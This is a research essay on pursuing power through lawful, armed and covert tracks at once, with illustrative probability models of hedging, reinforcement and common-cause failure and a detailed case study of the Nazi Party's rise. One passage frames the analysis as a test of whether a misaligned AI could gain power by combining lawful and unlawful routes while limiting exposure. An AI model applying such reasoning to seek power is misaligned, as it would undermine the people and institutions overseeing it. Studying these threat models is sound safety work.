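# Pursuing power by law and by force at once: the historical record and what it implies for AI

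## What a multi-track strategy is, and how to tell whether the tracks help each other

A multi-track strategy is the pursuit of power by two or more routes at the same time, under some common direction. Usually one route has been lawful, such as a party that stands in elections, and another illegal, such as a militia, a guerrilla army or a network of agents inside the state. The best-known examples are the Nazi Party in Germany before 1933, the Bolsheviks in Russia in 1917 and the Irish republican movement after 1981.

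A second route to power gives a party another way to win, but it can also weaken the first. A militia, for example, gives the government a reason to close the party. It may also frighten off voters who liked the programme, and it uses money and people that the party could have used. Whether a second route adds more safety or more danger depends largely on how the two routes affect each other, which is harder to observe than the strength of either.

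### Lawful, armed and covert tracks

A track is a route to power with its own methods, people and resources. The lawful track is elections, parliamentary work, holding office and any other activity the existing order permits. The armed track is organised violence, or the threat of it, by a militia, a guerrilla force or an armed crowd. The covert track is secret work to weaken, infiltrate or seize institutions from within, for instance by recruiting army officers or placing loyal people in a ministry.

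"Lawful" here means only that the government permits the activity. A party that campaigns legally to abolish elections is on the lawful track, however extreme its programme. It leaves that track when the government bans it, even if its members go on doing exactly what they did before. The borders between tracks are sometimes unclear. A parade of uniformed men may be legal and still work as a threat, in which case it counts as part of the armed track. A secret store of rifles also belongs to the armed track rather than the covert one, because the covert track works by influence inside institutions and the rifles are for use against those institutions.

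Tracks have "common direction" if some body, not necessarily a single commander, can divide money and people between them and tell one to hold back for the sake of the other. This requirement separates a multi-track strategy from several things that look like it.

Switching from force to elections over time is different from pursuing both at once. The Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement in Uruguay, did not take part in elections until more than ten years after their military defeat. The political scientist Aila Matanock, who has compiled the main dataset on armed groups in elections, judges that by then they were an entirely different organisation, and she gives the case as a reason for limiting how long she follows a group after its last attack (Matanock 2016, *Using violence, seeking votes*).

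A group that replaces war with elections under a peace settlement is also not following a multi-track strategy, though it can look like one. In 2006 Nepal's Maoist guerrillas signed an agreement with the government that provided for fighters to become candidates, and they contested the elections of 2008 and 2013. The Sandinistas in Nicaragua are even further from a multi-track strategy, since they held their elections in 1984, after they had already taken the state by force.

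The hardest cases to sort are parties and armed groups that share a cause and a constituency but answer to different people. Fortier's *The Overlooked Role of Political Parties in Violent Conflict* describes several. The Basque Nationalist Party joined a cross-party pact that helped to sideline the violent part of Basque nationalism, and in Quebec the institutional wing of the independence movement worked with the authorities to marginalise the Front de libération du Québec. An outsider could have mistaken either pair for two arms of one movement. Kurdish parties in Turkey have had a more ambiguous position. For decades they have stood in elections during the armed campaign of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), facing both repression from the state and voters who expected solidarity with the fighters. These cases still bear on the dangers of a second track, because one organisation can evidently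 harm another even when they have no common leadership. They are much weaker evidence about its benefits, because nobody was in a position to plan those benefits.

### Open and concealed, direct and indirect

Movements that do combine force with elections differ in how visibly they do it. Matanock and the political scientist Paul Staniland sort them into four strategies by combining two dimensions (Staniland 2017, *New working paper with Matanock*). *Directness* is whether the armed group runs its own candidates, and *openness* is whether it officially states its electoral positions.

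A group that is both direct and open becomes an armed political party, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, which fights and stands for parliament under one name. A group can also be direct but less open, by controlling a political wing that runs candidates while the armed organisation keeps a formal distance. Sinn Féin had this relation to the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) in the 1980s. Voters knew about the connection, so "concealed" would be a strong word for it, but the two had separate official standing, which can still matter a good deal when a government is deciding whom to ban.

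Indirect groups support or oppose other people's candidates instead of fielding their own. Some do so openly, by naming the politicians they favour or attacking the ones they oppose. *What Happens When Armed Groups Endorse Politicians?* (Matanock, 2020) mentions insurgents in Sri Lanka who targeted parties they disagreed with and, as a much milder example, a senior Taliban leader who reportedly endorsed Donald Trump in 2020. The Trump administration rejected the endorsement. Other groups secretly pass resources to parties that are nominally independent. In Colombia, the authorities arrested some politicians on charges of colluding with paramilitary groups (Good Authority, *Paramilitary groups helped storm the Capitol*, 2021). The political scientist Andres Uribe, who has studied Colombia and Peru, distinguishes "corruption", in which groups influence officials or voters by offering them something,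 from "capture", in which they do so with threats (summarised in Owens, *Armed Groups and Democratic Processes*).

In a multi-track strategy, the legal and armed efforts are under common direction. Parties with armed wings and armed groups with political wings qualify. So does secret backing, if the armed group has real control over the politicians it pays or threatens. An endorsement that the candidate neither sought nor wanted does not qualify, because it creates no common direction.

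Matanock and Staniland (2018), in *How and Why Armed Groups Participate in Elections*, trace a group's choice of strategy to its power and the popular support it expects, in interaction with whether the government tolerates or represses it. This makes it harder to learn from the record how well a strategy works. If armed parties turned out to reach office more often than armed groups without candidates, part of the reason would be that popular groups facing tolerant governments are the ones that form armed parties. Those groups might have done as well, or better, without the arms.

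### How rare the open form is

Matanock's dataset is the best available evidence on how often armed groups run for office. It covers the whole world from 1970 to 2010. She defines a militant group as a non-governmental body that uses violence outside the law for political aims. She and her research team drew the groups from existing databases of conflict and terrorism and checked them against news reports. They included 420 groups whose fighting killed too few people for the standard civil-conflict data. They counted a group as running for office if it had at least one candidate in a national legislative election, either from its own party or political wing or from a party with which it had announced an alliance. They searched election records for each year in which the group was attacking and for ten years afterwards.

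The resulting list has 752 groups, of which 102 (14 per cent) ever ran in elections. Most of those had finished fighting. Matanock counts 54 cases of groups starting to run after a peace agreement, involving 53 groups, and another 31 involving groups that had already won power or a state of their own. She counts only 24 new cases of what she calls violent participation, in which a group runs against a government with which it has no peace agreement. These involve 21 groups, a little under 3 per cent of the 752, including the Provisional IRA, Hezbollah and Pakistan's Mohajir Qaumi Movement.

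Not all of the 24 cases involve a group that campaigned while fighting. A case counts if there was no peace agreement, so elections held during a ceasefire are included, although Matanock reports that groups in the 24 cases typically kept attacking through the campaign. The participation rate also depends on which years are counted, because a group in a country without elections has no lawful track to add. When Matanock looks only at years in which the country voted, participation of all kinds reaches about a quarter in some of those years.

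The larger problem is that the count omits most local elections, all independent candidates, and all indirect support, whether open or secret. A group that bribed half a parliament but ran no candidates would appear as a non-participant. The count also omits coups, one of the main things a covert track might aim at. Matanock warns users of the data against concluding that a group with no candidates stayed out of politics, and in her later essay she suspects that most armed groups try to influence elections in some way. Open, direct participation seems to be rare, while concealed participation is probably common, though nobody has counted it.

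Rarity also doesn't show that the open form works badly, because few groups have enough support to win seats and also face a government that will let them try. The famous cases could just as easily lead us to overestimate how well two tracks work. The Nazis and the Bolsheviks, both too early for the dataset, are famous because they took power, and a list of movements that succeeded with two tracks doesn't show how many others failed.

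### Hedges and combinations

A movement may keep a second track for two different reasons. A *hedge* is a second track kept because it might succeed if the first fails. A *combination* is a set of tracks used together because one raises the other's chance of success, though the helping track may be unable to win anything by itself.

Political scientists draw a similar distinction. In *Fighting and Voting*, Dunning (2011) treats armed conflict and elections as strategic substitutes when a party either submits to the ballot box or tries to impose its will by force, and as complements when each can help the other. Violence may serve electoral aims, and an armed group may learn from election returns what the population wants, then exploit that in its campaign. Military planners face a similar ambiguity in the word "redundancy". In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore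 find four different structures behind the word and distinguish "true redundancy" from "portfolio diversification". A movement that hedges between elections and armed force looks more like a diversified portfolio, since it relies on two different methods rather than a backup copy of one.

Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. The numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured such chances for a real movement. Suppose a party has a 0.30 chance of reaching power lawfully, and that its militia, acting alone, would have a 0.20 chance of taking power by force. If the two attempts are independent, the movement fails only when both fail, so its total chance is

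1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

The militia adds 0.14 rather than its full 0.20 because the party would have won anyway in some of the cases where the militia would have won.

Assuming that the tracks are independent is generous, because both may depend on the same popular anger, so that the militia could win only in circumstances where the party would win anyway. The total chance of success then stays at 0.30, and the militia adds nothing as a hedge. At the other extreme, the militia succeeds only where the party fails, perhaps because the government has cancelled the election and outraged the country, and the total rises to 0.50. The value of the hedge therefore depends heavily on when the second track would work, and a leader who knows only that each track has a fair chance can't yet tell whether the pair is worth having.

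A movement can also match or beat a hedge's odds without running both tracks at once. If it tries elections first and takes up arms only if they fail, its chance of success is 0.30 + (0.7 × 0.2), again 0.44. If it keeps to elections and survives to fight a second one at the same odds, its chance of winning at least one of the two is 0.51. Having two chances is therefore not enough reason to run both tracks at once. Doing so may still make sense if the armed track takes years to prepare and must start early, if there will be no second election, or if the tracks help each other.

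Suppose they do. The existence of the militia makes rivals readier to offer the party a share of government, and this lifts the lawful chance from 0.30 to 0.50. The militia's own chance stays at 0.20. The total is now

1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60.

*Reinforcement* means that two tracks together do better than two unconnected attempts would. The party alone has a 0.30 chance of success, and adding an unconnected militia would raise the total to 0.44. Here the total is 0.60, so 0.14 of the gain comes from hedging and 0.16 from reinforcement. The party can also help the militia. If the party's legal offices and newspapers raise the militia's chance from 0.20 to 0.40 without changing the party's own chance, the total is 0.58.

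If the army would crush any rising, and everyone knows it, the armed chance is zero and the militia is worthless as a hedge. But if its presence still raises the lawful chance from 0.30 to 0.50, the movement's total chance is 0.50. The militia has added 0.20, more than the militia in the first example added with a one-in-five chance of taking the country by itself. An armed wing that could never beat the state can therefore still be useful, unless its purpose is to beat the state.

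### When one event defeats both tracks

So far the second track has at worst been useless, but it can also do harm. Engineers have studied why at length because they rely heavily on backups.

A *common-cause failure* is a single event that defeats several tracks at once. The term comes from reliability engineering, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as multiple component failures from shared root causes. For example, a nuclear plant keeps several diesel generators in case it loses outside power, but contaminated fuel can disable all of them together (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures*, 1999). Similarly, the DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that all three ran through (Don Norman, *With safety and security, more can be less*,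 2004).

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total chance of failure below the chance of the common-cause failure. If there is a 0.35 chance of a crackdown that destroys the whole movement, no number of additional tracks can raise its chance of success above 0.65.

That limit makes backups less useful than they seem, but a backup is dangerous only if it causes the shared failure itself. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were there to reduce. One of his reasons, in a passage that the decision-making website Farnam Street reproduces, is that extra components can create an error that makes all the components fail. A militia can do much the same to a legal party by provoking the government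 to ban a party it might otherwise have left alone.

Return to the independent hedge, with its total of 0.44, and suppose that having both tracks creates a 0.35 risk of a crackdown that destroys both before either can succeed. This is extra risk, over and above whatever the party would have faced alone, which the original 0.30 already reflects. The total becomes

0.44 × 0.65 = 0.286,

slightly worse than the 0.30 the party had before it acquired a militia. The break-even risk is 1 − (0.30 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.32. Below that the militia is worth having, and above it the movement would do better to disband it.

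The same crackdown risk has a different effect on a combination:

| Arrangement | Lawful chance | Armed chance | Total with no added crackdown risk | Total with a 0.35 risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful track alone | 0.30 | none | 0.30 | does not arise | does not arise |
| Independent hedge | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.286 | 0.32 |
| Combination | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
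| Combination, force cannot win alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

A movement can tolerate much more risk when its tracks reinforce each other than when the second track is only a hedge. At a risk of 0.35, adding a hedge leaves the movement worse off, but adding the militia still helps because it strengthens the other track, even though it could never win by itself.

One track can also harm another without destroying it. *Exposure* is the harm that one track does to another by revealing it, discrediting it or drawing punishment onto it. Suppose the militia provokes no ban but costs the party votes. In the hedging example, the party's lawful chance could fall from 0.30 to 0.125 before the militia's own 0.20 stopped making up for the loss. Discovery of one track can also expose the other, because police who arrest someone from one have reason to look at that person's friends in the other.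 Reactor operators follow the same reasoning. The NRC found that most common-cause problems at American reactors came to light during inspections rather than emergencies, typically when a defect in one component led the operators to check its counterpart.

Keeping the tracks apart, with separate members, separate money and as little contact as possible, lowers the risk that one raid or one informer brings down everything, but it also tends to stop the tracks from reinforcing each other. A party leader can hardly use the threat of a militia in bargaining while convincing everyone that the party has no connection with it. A headquarters that shelters armed preparations also lets the police find both tracks in one place. The contact that makes tracks useful to each other thus often makes them vulnerable together. I would not call this a law, since a movement may manage to let its rivals know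 of the connection and still be able to deny it in court.

The arithmetic counts only whether a movement wins power, though many movements have settled for concessions. It also counts all failures as equal, though a party that loses an election can usually stand again, while a movement that loses an uprising may have nobody left. Both omissions probably make the armed track look better than it is. Norman, summarising Sagan, also warns that people take more risks with a system when they believe it is safer. Leaders with a militia to fall back on might well take more risks in parliament than leaders without one.

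### What to look for in the record

We can't observe any of these chances in history. We know whether a movement with two tracks won or lost, but not how it would have done with only one, so outcomes alone are weak evidence of whether the second track helped. Better evidence comes from the decisions through which one track would have to affect the other. We can look at who offered office to the party, who signed the ban, what they feared at the time, and whether the lawful track did better or worse when the armed track grew or stopped.

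The tracks can affect each other in at least four ways. In *leverage*, force or the threat of it gives opponents more to lose by keeping the party out of office. In *cover*, the movement uses a lawful body or purpose to protect preparations for force. *Exposure* is the harm already described, and common-cause failure is its extreme form. In *displacement*, one track grows until the movement gives up the other, which ends the strategy without a defeat. A movement can show more than one of these, sometimes within the same year.

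A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This history can help test the claim that such a system could improve its chance of gaining power by using lawful and unlawful routes at the same time instead of relying on one. If the arithmetic above is any guide, that would depend on whether the routes helped each other and on how likely it was that the discovery of one would make them all fail.

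## Force as leverage for lawful office: the Nazi Party, 1923–1933

The Nazi Party took office in Germany by an ordinary constitutional act. On 30 January 1933 the president, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed the party's leader, Adolf Hitler, as chancellor, the head of the government. By then the party had a private army of several hundred thousand men, the *Sturmabteilung* (SA, or storm troopers), who had spent years fighting its opponents in the streets. The SA never defeated the police or the army, so if it helped Hitler into office, it did so through leverage, by making it harder for others to keep him out.

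In 1932, Hindenburg and a handful of advisers controlled access to office in Germany, so any leverage had to work on them. They could share power with the Nazis or govern without them, and governing without them meant obstruction in parliament, disorder in the cities and possibly a civil war. The SA could make governing without the Nazis harder, but it also made the party a more alarming partner. Force works as leverage only where the first effect outweighs the second, and it isn't obvious that it did in the Nazi case, at least until the last two months before Hitler became chancellor.

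### From the putsch to the policy of legality

The party had already tried force alone. In the Beer Hall Putsch of 8 and 9 November 1923, when it had about 55,000 members, it tried to seize power in Bavaria and planned to march on Berlin. The attempt collapsed within a day. A court convicted Hitler of treason, and the Bavarian authorities dissolved the party and the SA. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*, Hitler concluded after his release in December 1924 that the Nazis could not take Germany by force and would compete in elections instead, a course he called "legality".

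The Nazi Party's policy of legality applied to its methods, not its aims. Joseph Goebbels, the party's leader in Berlin, wrote in 1928 that the Nazis were entering parliament to arm themselves from democracy's own arsenal. That same year Wilhelm Frick, who led the party's members of parliament, assured the national interior ministry in writing that they wanted to overthrow the existing state completely, but by legal means. But at a meeting in October 1929, Frick said that the struggle would start with the ballot and could not end there, since history taught that blood must flow. American prosecutors at the Nuremberg trials later included this speech and many like it in the chapter *Means Used by the Nazi Conspirators in Gaining Control of the German State* of *Nazi Conspiracy & Aggression*.

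The party kept the SA when it re-formed in 1925, so it had a lawful and an armed track under one leader. For some years neither achieved much, and in the national election of May 1928 the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote. After the Depression began, they won 18 per cent in September 1930 and became the second-largest party in the Reichstag, the national parliament.

### The oath at Leipzig

Eleven days after that election, on 25 September 1930, Hitler testified before the supreme court in Leipzig at the treason trial of three young officers from the Ulm garrison. They were on trial because they had been discovered forming secret Nazi cells in the Reichswehr, the German army. The historian Gerhard Schulz, in his introduction to the government papers that Maurer and Wengst published in *Staat und NSDAP 1930-1932* (1977), writes that the officers had acted with the agreement of the party's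 headquarters in Munich. The party was therefore also working in secret.

Hitler swore that he sought power only by constitutional means. He also said that once the Nazis had won, heads would roll and those responsible for twelve years of bad government would have to answer for it (German History in Documents and Images, *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*, 1930). The two statements are compatible because the threat concerned what would happen after the Nazis had gained power.

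Listeners responded to different halves of the speech. *German Politics* (1930), a cabled report in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian, said that shares in Berlin and Frankfurt fell by 6 to 20 points, while the police ridiculed the alarm and called the speech pure propaganda. The generals chose to focus on the promise. They might have paid more attention to Lieutenant Richard Scheringer, one of the defendants, because a government can face down a militia only if its soldiers will shoot. Scheringer told the court that he would obey an order to shoot Communists but not an order to fire on men of his own persuasion, TIME reported in *Germany*.

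### What the SA did in election campaigns

The Nuremberg prosecutors quoted an official SA pamphlet that called possession of the streets the key to power in the state. They also quoted a similar passage by Hitler, who wrote that the movement needed hundreds of thousands of men in mass demonstrations rather than a few hundred conspirators with daggers and pistols.

The SA marched, guarded party meetings and broke up opponents' meetings. In Berlin, squads under Goebbels heckled speakers, then attacked the hall with rubber truncheons, brass knuckles and beer bottles. During the September 1930 election campaign, a large detachment went to a Social Democratic meeting, threw out everybody who disagreed with them and finished the meeting as their own. After the election, the head of Berlin's security police received at least five to ten reports of Nazi riots almost every day, according to evidence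 in *Nazi Conspiracy & Aggression*. Prosecutors selected the evidence in that collection, and the SA had reason to exaggerate its importance in its pamphlets, but police reports from the time describe much the same behaviour.

Most of this violence was small in scale. In *Political Violence in the Weimar Republic, 1918–1933*, the historian Dirk Schumann distinguishes it from the fighting of 1919 to 1921, in which both sides tried to kill or wound as many opponents as they could. He argues that the later brawls and ambushes followed a political rather than a military logic, and that the state could in principle have controlled them. A party trying to stay legal had good reason to keep violence at this level, where it frightened people without obliging the government to send in the army.

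### A treason case that nobody brought

The government had evidence against the party early on. Much of it came from Prussia, which held about three-fifths of the German population and had its own police and a government led by Social Democrats. The Prussian interior ministry wrote two reports on the Nazis in 1930. The first, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces as *Memorandum of the Prussian Ministry of the Interior on Nazi Agitation* (1930), dates from May and describes the party's propaganda. The second, from late August, sets out a legal case for treating the party as a treasonable organisation.

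In its August memorandum, the ministry argued that the Nazi leaders' threats committed the whole party. It reasoned that an ordinary party asks its members for little more than agreement, but the Nazi Party was also a disciplined league that expected every member to work actively for its aims. If the authorities resisted, the members would be bound to use illegal means. The ministry also cited evidence that the party was still trying to subvert the army and police, and concluded that the Nazis were pursuing the violent overthrow of the republic. The national interior ministry reached the same conclusion in its own memorandum. Robert Kempner, a lawyer who had worked in the Prussian ministry, later published the Prussian text under a title that means "the missed chance to stop the Nazis" (Kempner (1983), *Der verpaßte Nazi-Stopp*).

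On 30 October 1930 the interior minister, Joseph Wirth, presented this material to the cabinet but failed to persuade it. One colleague objected that belonging to a radical party was not enough to bar a man from the civil service. The chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, rejected the view that the Nazis were as dangerous as the Communists. In December the ministers agreed to postpone a decision, and Brüning warned against repeating the mistaken methods that earlier governments had used against the Social Democrats. His worry was reasonable, since the Social Democrats had grown through years of persecution. But Brüning also lacked a majority in parliament, and he was negotiating with Hitler and wanted to keep his options open.

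In February 1931 the supreme court upheld a ban on a Nazi newspaper in Silesia, finding that at least parts of the party were working towards a violent overthrow and that later statements had superseded the oath Hitler swore at Leipzig. A Prussian disciplinary court reached a similar finding the same year. But these rulings concerned only one newspaper and one official. The constitution protected opinions, including the political convictions of civil servants, and lawyers generally held that the state must prove unlawful conduct case by case. The government had also agreed to postpone the question of whether the party's aims were criminal until a treason case against Goebbels ended, and no end was in sight. Schulz remarks in Maurer and Wengst that the public paid less attention to the 1931 ruling than it had to the oath.

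The army had its own reasons for doing nothing. In January 1930 the defence minister, General Wilhelm Groener, told his troops that the Nazis, like the Communists, wanted to smash the state by force. After the Leipzig trial his ministry reversed its position. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany only a small army, and the generals wanted trained men in reserve. The SA had many. Early in 1931 General Kurt von Schleicher, the ministry's political manager, agreed with the SA's chief of staff, Ernst Röhm, that SA men could attend army training courses. If the party had been found treasonable, the army would have had to turn these men away and dismiss Nazi workers from its factories.

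Even Prussia hesitated to ban the SA. In February 1931 its interior minister, the Social Democrat Carl Severing, thought a ban unnecessary and the Nazis' appeal easy to destroy. By September he was much more worried, but he now doubted that the police could enforce a ban. He also expected banned storm troopers to move into the Stahlhelm, a conservative veterans' league that had Hindenburg as an honorary member. The reliability of the police was in question because the Nazis had won between 15 and 30 per cent of the vote in several Berlin police units in September 1930.

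The Boxheim documents, which came to light in November 1931, were plans for a Nazi takeover in the state of Hesse, written by Werner Best, a lawyer and local party official. They provided for rule by emergency decree and for food cards that Jews would be denied, so that they would starve. The plans assumed that Communists had already overthrown the government, so Best's defenders could say that he had plotted against a revolution rather than against the state. The Hessian parliament elected Best to its legislative commission and to the state's supreme court, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that his immunity as a judge protected him from the treason proceedings that the national authorities had intended to bring. Germany's supreme court in Leipzig dropped the case in October 1932.

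Frick had used office similarly. As interior minister of the state of Thuringia from January 1930, he put known Nazis in charge of the police in Weimar and Gera. When the national government protested, Frick answered that it made no sense to forbid policemen to be Nazis while the constitution let a Nazi be their minister. Each lawful post the party gained made it harder to describe as a conspiracy.

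### The SA ban and its price

The government did act once, during the presidential election of March and April 1932, when Hitler stood against Hindenburg. The Prussian police heard that the SA was preparing to mobilise, and on 17 March they raided Nazi offices. An editors' introduction to Groener (1932), *Wilhelm Groener on Banning the SA*, describes what they found as evidence that the SA had planned a coup if Hitler won. Schulz, more cautiously, says that the raids confirmed preparations for an alert, but that nobody could prove their purpose or date. Hitler sued, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish State Official Appears for Prussian Government Against Hitler Before Supreme Court* reports that he accused Prussia of acting unconstitutionally and demanded his documents back. The case ended in a settlement that helped neither side.

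By then Groener was interior minister as well as defence minister. The previous November he had told a friend that Hitler was doubly and triply tied to legality. On 2 April he wrote that the SA must go in any event. The state governments were pressing him to act and might have acted without him. He also now argued that no state could let a party keep its own army. Hindenburg won re-election on 10 April, and three days later a decree banned the SA and its smaller partner, the SS.

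The police carried out the ban without a fight, because the storm troopers had expected it and made preparations. Their failure to resist suggests they had little military value, but their political value became clear over the next two months. Under pressure from the nationalist right, Hindenburg abandoned Groener on 12 May (Weimarer Republik e.V., *May 1932*). At the end of the month he dismissed Brüning too, partly because of Schleicher's intrigues, and appointed Franz von Papen, a conservative with almost no support in parliament. Papen needed the Nazis to tolerate his government. They demanded new elections and an end to the ban, which he lifted in June.

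The party had used its votes to get the ban on its militia lifted, which was the reverse of using force as leverage for office. The ban also allows a rough test of how much those votes depended on the SA. Hitler took just under 37 per cent in the presidential run-off on 10 April, before the ban. The party took 36 per cent in the Prussian state election on 24 April, with the SA banned, and 37.3 per cent in the national election on 31 July, with the SA legal again. These were different elections, and banned storm troopers could still hand out leaflets, but the figures give no sign that the party's support that spring depended on having uniformed men on the streets.

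### Refusal in August

That summer's campaign was the bloodiest of the period. In Prussia alone, clashes between Nazis and the left killed at least 105 people in June and July, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Political Violence in 1933*. Papen used one of the worst incidents, which the SA had started in Altona, as a pretext to depose the Prussian government on 20 July. The new administration soon lifted the rule that kept Nazis out of the civil service. The SA's violence had thus helped remove the government that had built the treason case against it, although Papen already wanted to remove the Prussian Social Democrats.

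The election of 31 July made the Nazis the largest party, and Hitler demanded the chancellorship. He had never done better at the polls, and the SA was growing more violent each week. A press cable of 11 August, *Nazis Restive* in the newspaper archive Papers Past, carried a headline about a threatened march on Berlin. If force gave the party leverage, it should have worked then.

Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor on 13 August, as *Otto Meissner's Minutes of the Second Meeting between Hitler and Hindenburg* (1932) record. The Greymouth Evening Star's *German Crisis* (1932) reported that the president was understood to have told Hitler he was able and ready to curb any violent attempt to take power. According to the Holocaust Memorial Museum's history, the SA's conduct since the election had also worried Hindenburg and his advisers. Violence probably counted against Hitler in August,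 because the president still had Papen, whom he liked, and believed the army would back him.

Nine days later a court sentenced five Nazis to death for a murder in the Silesian village of Potempa. Hitler telegraphed the men that he felt bound to them in unlimited loyalty and that their freedom was a matter of honour. Hermann Göring, another party leader, wrote that they were not murderers and sent their families 1,000 marks. Hitler had claimed the SA's violence as his own about as fully as he could, and it did him no legal harm. On 2 September the government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment.

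In the election of 6 November the Nazis fell to 33.1 per cent. Potempa may well have driven some middle-class voters back to the conservative German National People's Party, which gained ground. But turnout also fell, voters and party workers were exhausted, and Hitler had annoyed many supporters by turning down a lesser post in August. We can't tell from national totals how much each of these contributed to the loss.

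### The army's fear of civil war

After the November election, the Nazis and Communists still held more than half the seats between them, so no government could survive a vote in parliament without one or the other. Hitler again declined to compromise in a letter of 24 November, *Hitler Rejects Hindenburg's Offer of a Conference* (1932). Papen proposed to govern without parliament and use the army against any resistance.

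Schleicher, now defence minister, had already asked his staff whether the army could do this. In late November Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott ran an exercise in which the army and police faced a general strike, risings by both Nazis and Communists, and a threat from Poland. Ott reported to the cabinet on 2 December that the army and police could not cope with all of these at once. Papen's ministers deserted him. Papen later recalled Hindenburg saying that he was too old to take responsibility for a civil war. Hindenburg made Schleicher chancellor instead.

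The exercise is the best single piece of evidence that the SA had made it riskier to keep Hitler out of office. But Ott found only that the army could not meet several emergencies at once, one of which was the SA, and not that the SA could beat the army. Schleicher also wanted Papen's job and gained from a pessimistic finding. Still, the report persuaded people because its premise was plausible, and it would have been much less plausible if the Nazis had had only voters.

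Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office, gave a compatible account after the war. Meissner (1945), in *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*, swore that Papen fell because he wanted to fight the Nazis and could not find the necessary support in the army. General Schleicher hoped to split the Nazis or bring them into his government, and failed at both. By the middle of January 1933 he was asking Hindenburg for emergency powers to fight them, a policy he had opposed a few weeks earlier. So although Schleicher had relied on the exercise, he did not regard a fight as impossible when his own position depended on it. Hindenburg, who had constitutional doubts, refused him the powers.

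Papen had meanwhile opened talks with Hitler and was trying to persuade the president. According to Meissner, the argument that finally won Hindenburg over was that the conservatives in the cabinet would restrict Hitler's freedom of action. Papen then added that a Nazi revolt and civil war were likely if they missed this opportunity. Meissner was not a neutral witness, since he was speaking to Allied investigators about decisions in which he had taken part, and prosecutors used his statement against Papen. But if he had mainly wanted to excuse the president's circle, he would probably have emphasized the danger of civil war more and Papen's belief that he could manage Hitler less.

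### Did the SA help?

Historians disagree about how much the SA helped Hitler reach office. Some argue that its violence weakened the republic until a government without the Nazis seemed to risk civil war. Others argue that the violence lost the party votes and respectability, and that Hitler reached office because a few conservatives helped him when his support was falling. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum treats the party's popularity as important, but says this small group's choices explain how and why he came to power when he did.

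Schumann thinks that violence as such never fundamentally threatened the republic, even in 1932. It did damage because the right used it as an argument, stoking fears of a civil war that the Communists were supposedly preparing and presenting authoritarian rule as the way to prevent it. On this account, the SA did not need to be strong enough to win, as long as someone with access to the president could cite the danger of civil war. In January 1933, Papen was in a position to do so.

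This seems closer to the evidence than either of the simpler views, though votes mattered more than force. Without the support of a third of the electorate, Hitler would have been of no use to Papen, and the SA would have been just a problem for the police. In a May 1930 report, even the Prussian ministry, which had good reason to blame intimidation, attributed the party's growth mainly to economic distress (Jewish Virtual Library, *The Nazi Party* (1930)).

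The Nazis' votes and violence ruled out different alternatives to appointing Hitler. Nazi and Communist seats made it impossible to govern through parliament. That left government by decree with the army behind it, which the SA made look dangerous to the men who would have had to run it. Either the votes or the violence alone would have left Hindenburg an easier alternative. In August 1932 he still thought he had one in Papen, but by late January 1933 he had given up both Papen's plan and Schleicher's.

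It is harder to say what would have happened to a Nazi Party with the same votes but no SA. Papen might still have wanted it as a partner and might have brought it into government sooner, since the SA's behaviour had helped alarm the president's circle in August. But Papen and Hindenburg would have had less reason to give it the top post, which both had refused it in the summer. The SA probably affected the terms of the bargain more than whether one was made.

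### From appointment to the Enabling Act

Hitler's first cabinet contained only two other Nazis, Frick and Göring. Frick became interior minister, and Göring soon took over the interior ministry of Prussia, a state the national government had controlled since Papen's coup in July 1932. Conservatives held every other ministry, and Papen, as vice-chancellor, was confident that they could control Hitler. They judged their strength by their number of posts and overlooked what the Nazis could do with police powers and their own militia.

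In mid-February Göring ordered the Prussian police to help the SA and SS instead of hindering them, and shortly afterwards he enrolled men from both as auxiliary police. By the end of February, an SA man who beat up a Social Democrat, which had been a crime in January, might be acting as an officer of the state. The party now directed the government's use of force and no longer needed leverage over it.

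On 27 February an arsonist burned down the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties and let the national government take over the states. The police and the SA arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. In the election of 5 March the Nazis won almost 44 per cent of the vote and their conservative partners won 8 per cent. Even after weeks of terror, the Nazis lacked a majority of their own, and the coalition was well short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

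The government used both law and force to get an Enabling Act through parliament. The Act would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. The government kept the Communist deputies out, manipulated the parliamentary rules and posted SS men in the opera house where the deputies met on 23 March. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour, and only the Social Democrats voted against. Two days earlier, Hindenburg, Hitler, Frick and Papen had signed an amnesty for crimes committed in the struggle for the "national revolution", and the Potempa murderers went free that year.

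### A combination that looked like a hedge

Some evidence suggests that the party kept the SA as a hedge in case elections failed. Frick had said openly that the ballot was only a beginning. Best had drafted plans for a seizure of power, and the SA had made some kind of preparation in March 1932. At a conference of intelligence officials in December 1931, a senior official named Menzel described the party as increasingly committed to legal means, though not to legal ends. He said it still had what lawyers call conditional intent, meaning that it was ready to take power illegally if it had to. Schulz, in Maurer and Wengst, considers this judgement accurate.

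The party's conduct in 1932, when elections seemed to be failing, counts against this reading. The government banned the SA in April, and it dispersed. Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August, and the party did not march on Berlin. In November it lost about two million votes, and its leaders still kept negotiating. Each time they could have turned to force as an alternative and did not, presumably because they expected the army to crush an uprising as the Bavarian police had in 1923.

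The Nazi case is therefore much closer to the last row of the table in the previous section, a combination in which force cannot win alone. But the SA could improve the party's terms only while other people believed it was a hedge. Papen's warning of a revolt would not have influenced a president who was sure that the storm troopers would go home when told to.

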